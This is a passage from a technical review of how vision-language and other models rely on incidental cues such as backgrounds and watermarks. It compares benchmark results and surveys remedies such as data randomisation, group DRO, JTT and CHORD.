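The newest model in the SpurLens experiments is Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from February 2026, which a later version of the paper added. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), published in August, introduces a method called PURGE and also tests Qwen3.5-9B, along with two older models. These are the results before any correction:

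| Test | LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) | Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | Qwen3.5-9B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SpuBench, accuracy | 59.7% | 73.8% | 60.1% |
| Objects with and without usual context, accuracy | 54.4% | 62.7% | 59.8% |
| Same test, worst group | 32.0% | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| Causal-HalBench, points lost on altered images | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Newer models don't always do better on these tests. The 2026 model did worse than the 2025 one on every measure except worst-group accuracy, where it was 1.2 points ahead, and it was barely better than the 2024 model on MM-SpuBench.

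However, the absolute scores are hard to trust. In 2024, a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 scored 32.6% on MM-SpuBench, far below the 59.7% in the table. The discrepancy for Qwen3.5-9B is larger. The context test and SpurLens both use COCO to test whether a model can tell if an object is present. The model's four COCO results in SpurLens correspond to an average accuracy of about 94%, with 86.4% in the worst group, compared with 59.8% and 47.5% in the PURGE experiments. Different photographs, prompts or ways of reading the answers must account for much of this gap, and these details seem to matter more than the choice of model.

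*CounterCount* (2026) covers more models but tests a different kind of expectation. It gives 16 vision-language models pairs of synthetic images that differ only in the number of some feature, such as a dog with four legs and the same dog with five. Accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people stayed close to 100%. Most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. This is strong evidence that prior knowledge can override what is in an image, but the misleading cue is the identity of the subject rather than something incidental like the background.

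Synthetic images have their own biases. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 candidate images (36.4%) were usable for a counting test, compared with 88.9% for a colour test. One likely reason is that image generators also tend to produce familiar arrangements. A test built from synthetic images may therefore leave out the unusual scenes that generators are worst at drawing.

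Real photographs avoid this problem but are hard to balance. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota (2025) found that scores meant to measure gender bias partly reflect other image features that correlate with gender. Hirota also noted that colour and background are difficult to annotate fully.

SpuriVerse, SpurLens and PURGE do not cover the strongest proprietary models of late 2026. The experiment on MM-IMDb tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but it removed whole posters and so did not isolate an incidental cue. It is unclear how much the best current models rely on such cues.

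### Whether larger and newer models rely on cues less

Larger models usually recognise objects better, so they should need the surroundings less. On MM-SpuBench, LLaVA-1.6's score rose from 32.6% with a 7-billion-parameter language model to 50.1% with 13 billion and 74.7% with 34 billion. But the three versions use different language models, and the smallest may have struggled with the questions themselves.

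Other pairs of models suggest that scale can raise ordinary accuracy without helping where a cue misleads. On SpuriVerse, the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 4.5 points lower than the 11-billion-parameter version on the synthetic images with cues, but 5.2 points higher on the other questions. The larger Qwen2.5-VL was no better than the smaller one on the synthetic images. CLIP ViT-L/14 beat the smaller ViT-B/32 by 8.2 points on average, but by only 0.1 points in the worst group.

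How older and newer models compare depends on the measure. On COCO, the hallucination gap in SpurLens shrank from 11.7 points for Qwen2-VL to 6.5 for Qwen3.5, but the cue made a false report about 7.5 times as likely for the older model and 23 times as likely for the newer one. On a set of ImageNet photographs, the gap instead grew from 11.6 to about 17 points, while the ratio fell from about 24 to 10. Hosseini and colleagues caution against comparing models directly, and the cues they selected can differ from model to model.

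A model can also make fewer mistakes without giving a cue any less weight. Suppose a street scene multiplies the odds of answering "hydrant" by 8 in both a weak model and a strong one. The photograph contains no hydrant, and based on the other evidence alone, the odds are 1 to 20 in the weak model and 1 to 1,000 in the strong one. The street raises the probability from 5% to 29% in the weak model, but only from 0.1% to 0.8% in the strong one. If the photograph is so blurred that the strong model's odds without the street are also 1 to 20, the street raises its probability to 29% too.

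Larger models would then make fewer mistakes on clear photographs, and their remaining reliance on incidental cues would show only when the object is hard to see. Experimenters could check for this by giving old and new models the same photographs with the same cues, including many small, dark and blurred objects.

### Whether reasoning helps

The results for models that reason before answering are mildly encouraging. On SpuriVerse's synthetic images, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 3 and 4 points higher than GPT-4o. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step raised accuracy on these images by 5.5 points for GPT-4o, 7.0 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 8.4 for Llama 3.2 11B. Yang and colleagues call the improvements insignificant, which seems too dismissive given that all three models improved. However, Llama's score without reasoning was 42.6% in their main experiment and only 29.8%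 in the step-by-step experiment, so other details of the setup can matter more than reasoning.

*CounterCount* also reports that reasoning made models rely more on the image and less on the usual number. The benefit was less clear in SpurLens. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the image before answering cut its false reports in photographs with the cue from 9.5% to 4.0%, but lowered recognition from 91.9% to 82.3% when the object appeared without the cue. Recognition with the cue fell by only 2.9 points, so the model became more reluctant to answer "yes", especially when the surroundings were unusual.

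Training a model to reason could also preserve a shortcut. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct guess from the background gets the same reward as a correct answer based on the object. *Evidence-RL* (2026) makes the similar point that a model can answer correctly with or without relying on visual evidence, and that further training can strengthen either behaviour, depending on what the reward measures.

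As with the self-reports about film genres, the model's written reasoning can't show which of these happened. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases when tested without images.

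## What reduces reliance on an incidental cue

A remedy for a shortcut has worked if changing the cue affects the model's answers less than before. A higher score on an ordinary test doesn't show this, because relying on the cue can also raise that score. Some remedies require knowing in advance which cue is the problem, some also require knowing its value for every training example, and some require neither.

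### Changing the data

If the cue is known, the simplest remedy is to break its link with the label in the training data. In the earlier example of 500 horror films and 500 comedies, 400 posters in each genre have the usual colour and 100 have the other one. Discarding 300 of the usual posters from each genre balances the colours but leaves only 400 of the 1,000 films. Giving every poster a random colour, dark or light, breaks the link and keeps all the films. Doing this to only half of the posters would still leave 65% of horror films and 35% of comedies with dark ones, so colour would still help predict genre. Starting deepfake clips at random points likewise keeps a detector from depending on the opening silence.

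Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested the effect of randomising incidental cues in training, using photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a semi-transparent watermark. In the original training data, the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time and the watermark matched it 90% of the time. Because the pictures are composites, Alavi could measure reliance directly by testing the same birds with every combination of background and watermark. An ordinary network was 98.9% accurate on test pictures with the same distribution as the training data, but only 66.5% accurate on the worst combination. Randomising the background in training raised worst-combination accuracy to 93.4%, and randomising both cues raised it to 98.2%.

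The edits must not change the core cue. To imitate a faulty editing tool, Alavi replaced the bird with the wrong type in 5% of the training pictures without changing the label. When only the background was randomised, accuracy on the worst combination fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In the pictures with the wrong bird, the watermark still predicted the label, but the bird contradicted it.

### Removing the cue from the representation

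Adversarial removal leaves the data alone and changes what the network encodes. For film posters, a second network, the adversary, tries to recover the poster's colour from the classifier's internal features. The classifier learns to predict the genre while making the adversary fail:

classifier's loss = genre error − λ × adversary's colour error

The classifier and the adversary train together. The adversary learns to detect any colour information left in the classifier's features, and the classifier learns to remove it while still predicting genre. The number λ sets how much genre accuracy can be lost in exchange for removing colour information.

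Colour is hard to hide from an adversary because genre predicts it. In the example, an adversary that could recover only the genre would still predict the colour correctly for 80% of films, so hiding colour completely would mean hiding genre too. Balancing the data first or training a separate adversary for each genre avoids this.

A classifier may still use colour even when an adversary fails to detect it, because the adversary can miss information that affects the answer, as a probe did in Huang and Chang's experiment on counting shapes. Recolouring the test posters is still the way to find out. FiLoRA's gates are a more flexible alternative to adversarial training, as they are meant to reduce the influence of a group of cues on request without erasing them.

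### Giving more weight to the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a model can neglect a small group at little cost. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst. It needs a group label for every training example, such as "horror film with a light poster", but not for new examples. With L_g(θ) for the average loss of a model θ on group g, the aim is

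min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical way to train such a model. Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. The algorithm measures a group's loss L_g, multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × L_g), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model, taking larger steps for groups with more weight.

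Suppose a film classifier relies on colour, so it does badly on horror films with light posters and comedies with dark ones. With η = 0.5 and the losses held fixed, the weights change as follows:

| Group | Share of films | Loss | Initial weight | After 1 update | After 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror, dark poster | 40% | 0.2 | 25% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Horror, light poster | 10% | 1.4 | 25% | 34.3% | 68.1% |
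| Comedy, dark poster | 10% | 1.0 | 25% | 28.1% | 25.1% |
| Comedy, light poster | 40% | 0.2 | 25% | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The average loss over all films is 0.4, but the loss on horror films with light posters is 1.4. In real training, that loss would fall as training gave the group more weight. Comedies with dark posters would then become the worst group and gain weight. Relying more on colour would help neither group, so the model has to learn from something else, ideally from the plot.

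Weighting the groups differently during training can fail in a large network, which can memorise the few unusual examples. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the weighting makes no difference. On CelebA's hair-colour task, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst test group. A strong penalty on large network parameters made memorising harder and raised group DRO's accuracy in that group to 86.7%, while ordinary training's fell to 37.8%.

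Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with a simpler method that samples every group equally often. These are the results after tuning each method:

| Dataset (incidental cue) | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA (gender) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
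| MNLI (negation) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Equal sampling accounts for most of the gain on the two image datasets, but on MNLI it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Lower reliance on the cue would raise the worst-group score, but the groups contain different birds, people and sentences, so a higher score could also reflect those differences. Alavi's composites avoid this problem by putting the same birds in every group. On them, group DRO raised the worst result from 66.5% to 85.6%, so reliance fell, but by less than when both cues were randomised.

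### Learning from an easy model's mistakes

Labelling a cue in every training example is expensive, and often nobody knows which cue to label. *Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced JTT, a method that trains one model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second. Suppose the first model predicts a film's genre only from the colour of its poster. Its mistakes are the 100 horror films with light posters and the 100 comedies with dark ones. If each mistake counts four times when training the second model, the 100 exceptions in each genre balance the 400 films with the usual poster colour, and colour no longer predicts genre.

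The first model must be fairly weak, since one that fits all the training data leaves no mistakes for the second model to learn from. Some of the films it gets wrong will also be mislabelled, or difficult for reasons unrelated to colour. JTT still uses group labels to choose its settings, though only on a small validation set.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, try to separate mistakes caused by an incidental cue from other mistakes. Their method, CHORD, uses several pretrained networks, since a cue that is hard to isolate in one network's features may stand out in another's. It has four steps:

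1. The original model and the other networks each turn every example into a list of numbers. CHORD averages these lists for each class.
2. For each network, it flags the examples that are closer to another class's average than to their own.
3. It returns to the original model's features and shrinks those that separate the flagged examples from the rest of their class. It keeps the flagged examples that the original model had also misplaced and that now move back to their own class.
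4. It trains a new final layer for the original model on equal numbers of these examples and ordinary ones. An example that several networks flagged tends to appear more often.

The comparison below includes CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are the incidental cue for toxicity:

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, JTT | Worst group, CHORD | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, CHORD |
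|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 93.1% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 90.8% |
| MNLI | 68.1% | 72.6% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 69.3% | 80.5% | 69.9% | 92.3% | 88.2% |

CHORD did about as well as group DRO or better on three of the four datasets, without using group labels. The other networks seem to help. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with the original model's features alone, and 75.3% when random groupings replaced those from the six pretrained networks. JTT's results depend heavily on the setup. In Alavi's experiments, it reached only 49.8% on CelebA, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training.

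Li and colleagues also tested CHORD on the sound recordings in CREMA-D, with groups defined by emotion together with the actor's sex, race or age. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 59.6% to 67.0%, and overall accuracy stayed at 77.1%. The gain is useful but is weak evidence about shortcuts, because an actor's sex or age barely predicts the intended emotion in CREMA-D. A low score for older actors could simply mean that the model had few older voices to learn from. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model relies on individual speakers' identities.

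Alavi uses a classifier's mistakes to describe the cue in words. A vision-language model captions the pictures that are difficult for the classifier and those it classifies confidently. A language model turns the differences between the captions into hypotheses, such as that the background matters. Alavi then edits the pictures to test whether the classifier's output changes. In Waterbirds, this method correctly identified the background as the cue.

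The cue was harder to edit than to identify. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.1% with ordinary training, 80.0% with AI-generated background edits, and 93.5% with exact background swaps. The generated edits rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

### Causal methods for sentiment

Several methods for judging sentiment in videos try to separate features with a stable link to the label from features whose link may change. Two recent ones were tested on both the usual division of the MOSI film reviews and a shifted one. They are CmIR, from Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, and CaMIB, from Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding*. Both papers compare their method with ITHP,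 an earlier fusion method without a causal component. The table gives accuracy at telling positive from negative clips:

| Model | Same-distribution test | Shifted test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CmIR | 89.6% | 84.4% | 5.2 |
| ITHP, in the CmIR paper | 88.5% | 81.3% | 7.2 |
| CaMIB | 89.8% | 84.4% | 5.4 |
| ITHP, in the CaMIB paper | 88.2% | 81.2% | 7.0 |

CmIR's lead over ITHP grows from 1.1 to 3.1 points on the shifted test, and CaMIB's from 1.6 to 3.2. On a finer, seven-level sentiment scale, CmIR loses only 1.3 points, compared with 6.4 for ITHP. These results suggest that the new methods handle the shift better. They don't show which cue is responsible, because the two tests contain different clips and neither paper reports changing one cue while keeping the rest of a clip fixed.

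There are also reasons to doubt that the methods work as intended. CmIR splits the features of each modality into a part it uses for prediction and a part it sets aside. Ideally, it would learn the split from several environments in which incidental cues were linked to sentiment in different ways. MOSI has no such labelled environments, so Mai and Han simulate them by adding different amounts of random noise to the features, and require the predictive part to stay the same. But noise doesn't change the link between a cue and the label. If smiling reviewers are usually positive in the training data, they still are after noise is added, and a broad smile may remain easier to detect than a subtle change in tone. Mai and Han acknowledge that noise may not capture real shifts.

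CaMIB divides the combined features with a learned mask. It predicts sentiment from the "causal" part and penalises information about sentiment in the "shortcut" part. It then pairs the causal part of each clip with shortcut parts from other clips, keeping the original label. This is similar to recolouring posters at random, but inside the network, and it helps only if the mask puts the incidental cue in the shortcut part. The penalty discourages this, because a shortcut does predict the label in training. Of the changes Jiang and colleagues tried, removing the penalty made the least difference, which they attribute to the shortcut part already containing little information about the label. The shortcut part may therefore have contained mostly noise.

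*Towards Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Debiasing via Bias Purification* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead corrects the output of a trained model. It subtracts the model's prediction for an average input and its prediction for the less meaningful words alone. For one model, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 86.3% on MOSI and from 85.6% to 87.3% on MOSEI. Both tests use data from the same distribution as the training set, so these gains, like those reported for CCIM and CLEF, don't show that reliance fell. The search for the best amount to subtract also allows negative values, which would add the supposed bias to the prediction.

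### Several shortcuts at once

Suppressing one incidental cue can make another more damaging. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture shows a city or country car against a background, beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Many existing remedies reduced the harm from one cue but increased it from the other. In Alavi's later experiments, JTT removed the loss of accuracy caused by unusual backgrounds, but an unusual object still lowered accuracy by 16.4 points, more than under ordinary training.

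A simple model from Alavi's paper explains how this can happen. Each cue has a strength, which counts for the correct label when the cue is right and against it when the cue is misleading. The model is correct if the total is positive. Suppose the plot has a strength of 2, poster colour 2 and the style of the lettering 3, and that the plot always points to the right genre:

| Films | Total with colour | Total after removing colour |
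|---|---|---|
| Both colour and lettering help | 7 | 5 |
| Only colour misleads | 3 | 5 |
| Only lettering misleads | 1 | −1 |
| Both mislead | −3 | −1 |

When colour is removed, films with misleading lettering whose colour used to help change from correct to incorrect. The strength of the lettering is still 3, but colour and plot together used to outweigh it. Reversing the lettering moves the total by 6 points with or without colour, but it can change the answer on films whose colour used to help only after colour is removed. The worst total still improves, from −3 to −1.

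The bird photographs follow this pattern. Randomising the background in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Each change still raised accuracy on the combination of cues where it had been lowest. Removing every cue isn't always necessary, because the plot only has to outweigh the remaining cues combined.

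*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones. Li and colleagues found a previously unknown shortcut in ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to the test images reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from 76.1% to 49.4%.

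In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) aim to reduce reliance on several shortcuts without knowing what they are. They train one model with an extra penalty on confident mistakes. A second model learns from the first while random masking hides 10% to 20% of the positions it would otherwise attend to, so it can't always rely on the same positions. On photographs with added watermarks, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.2% with random backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with random watermarks, and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both. Accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data barely changed.

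MiMu's results on text were more mixed. The task was to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and the shifted test used pairs that share most of their words. Accuracy on non-duplicates rose from 23.2% to 54.6%, but accuracy on real duplicates fell from 85.2% to 69.8%. A model that relies less on shared words will also miss some duplicates it could have identified from those words.

### When the price is worth paying

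Removing an informative cue usually lowers accuracy where its link with the label still holds. In the film example with three cues, the majority vote's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 66.7% when the colour link reversed, while the plot rule, the best one without colour, stayed at 85%. If colour points to the right genre in a share c of new films, the vote's accuracy is

0.595 + 0.36c

This equals 85% when c is about 71%. When c is lower, removing colour improves accuracy. If the link can only stay the same or reverse completely, removing colour raises expected accuracy when the chance of reversal is more than about 15%.

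Giving up an incidental cue can reduce accuracy much more when the core cue is hard to use. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network had to tell small pictures of cats from dogs and could also use four artificial cues, such as a coloured border. It was 99.2% accurate on the same-distribution test and always wrong on the worst combination of cues. The animals alone supported an accuracy of only about 73%. Giving up the cues would not be worthwhile if they were sure to stay, but the 99.2% is a poor measure of how well the network recognises cats.

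Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure to protect. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, Li and colleagues report that CHORD lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.6% but raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 31.2% to 71.4%. A hospital might accept that trade-off if this group contains patients whose illness the original model usually misses, but it would also need to know what new kinds of mistakes the model makes on other patients.

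Removing a cue completely is often too crude when the cue is real evidence, such as a funeral in emotion recognition. If the training photographs exaggerate how often mourners are sad, rebalancing them to match the rate where the model will be used corrects the exaggeration and keeps the evidence. This requires a reasonable estimate of that rate. When nobody can provide one, or when the rate varies widely from place to place, the case for making the model ignore the scene is stronger.
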